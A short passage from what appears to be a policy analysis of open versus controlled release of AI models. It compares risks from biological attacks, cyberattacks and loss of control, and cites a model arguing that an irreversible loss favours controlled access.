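| Loss of control | Unclear | Yes, if nobody can ever reverse it | No, since there may be no attacker to match |

The argument against relying on average parity is therefore strongest for biological attacks, because more capable models could plausibly help more people carry them out and the worst outcomes might be permanent. The argument is weak for cyberattacks, although defenders may have some very bad years before they catch up.

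A model's hacking skills and its knowledge of pathogens are in the same weights, so a developer cannot release one without the other unless filtering can reliably separate them. Otherwise, the developer has to judge whether the whole model is safe to publish by its most dangerous capability. In Commey's model, a large enough irreversible loss makes controlled access better than open release, no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.
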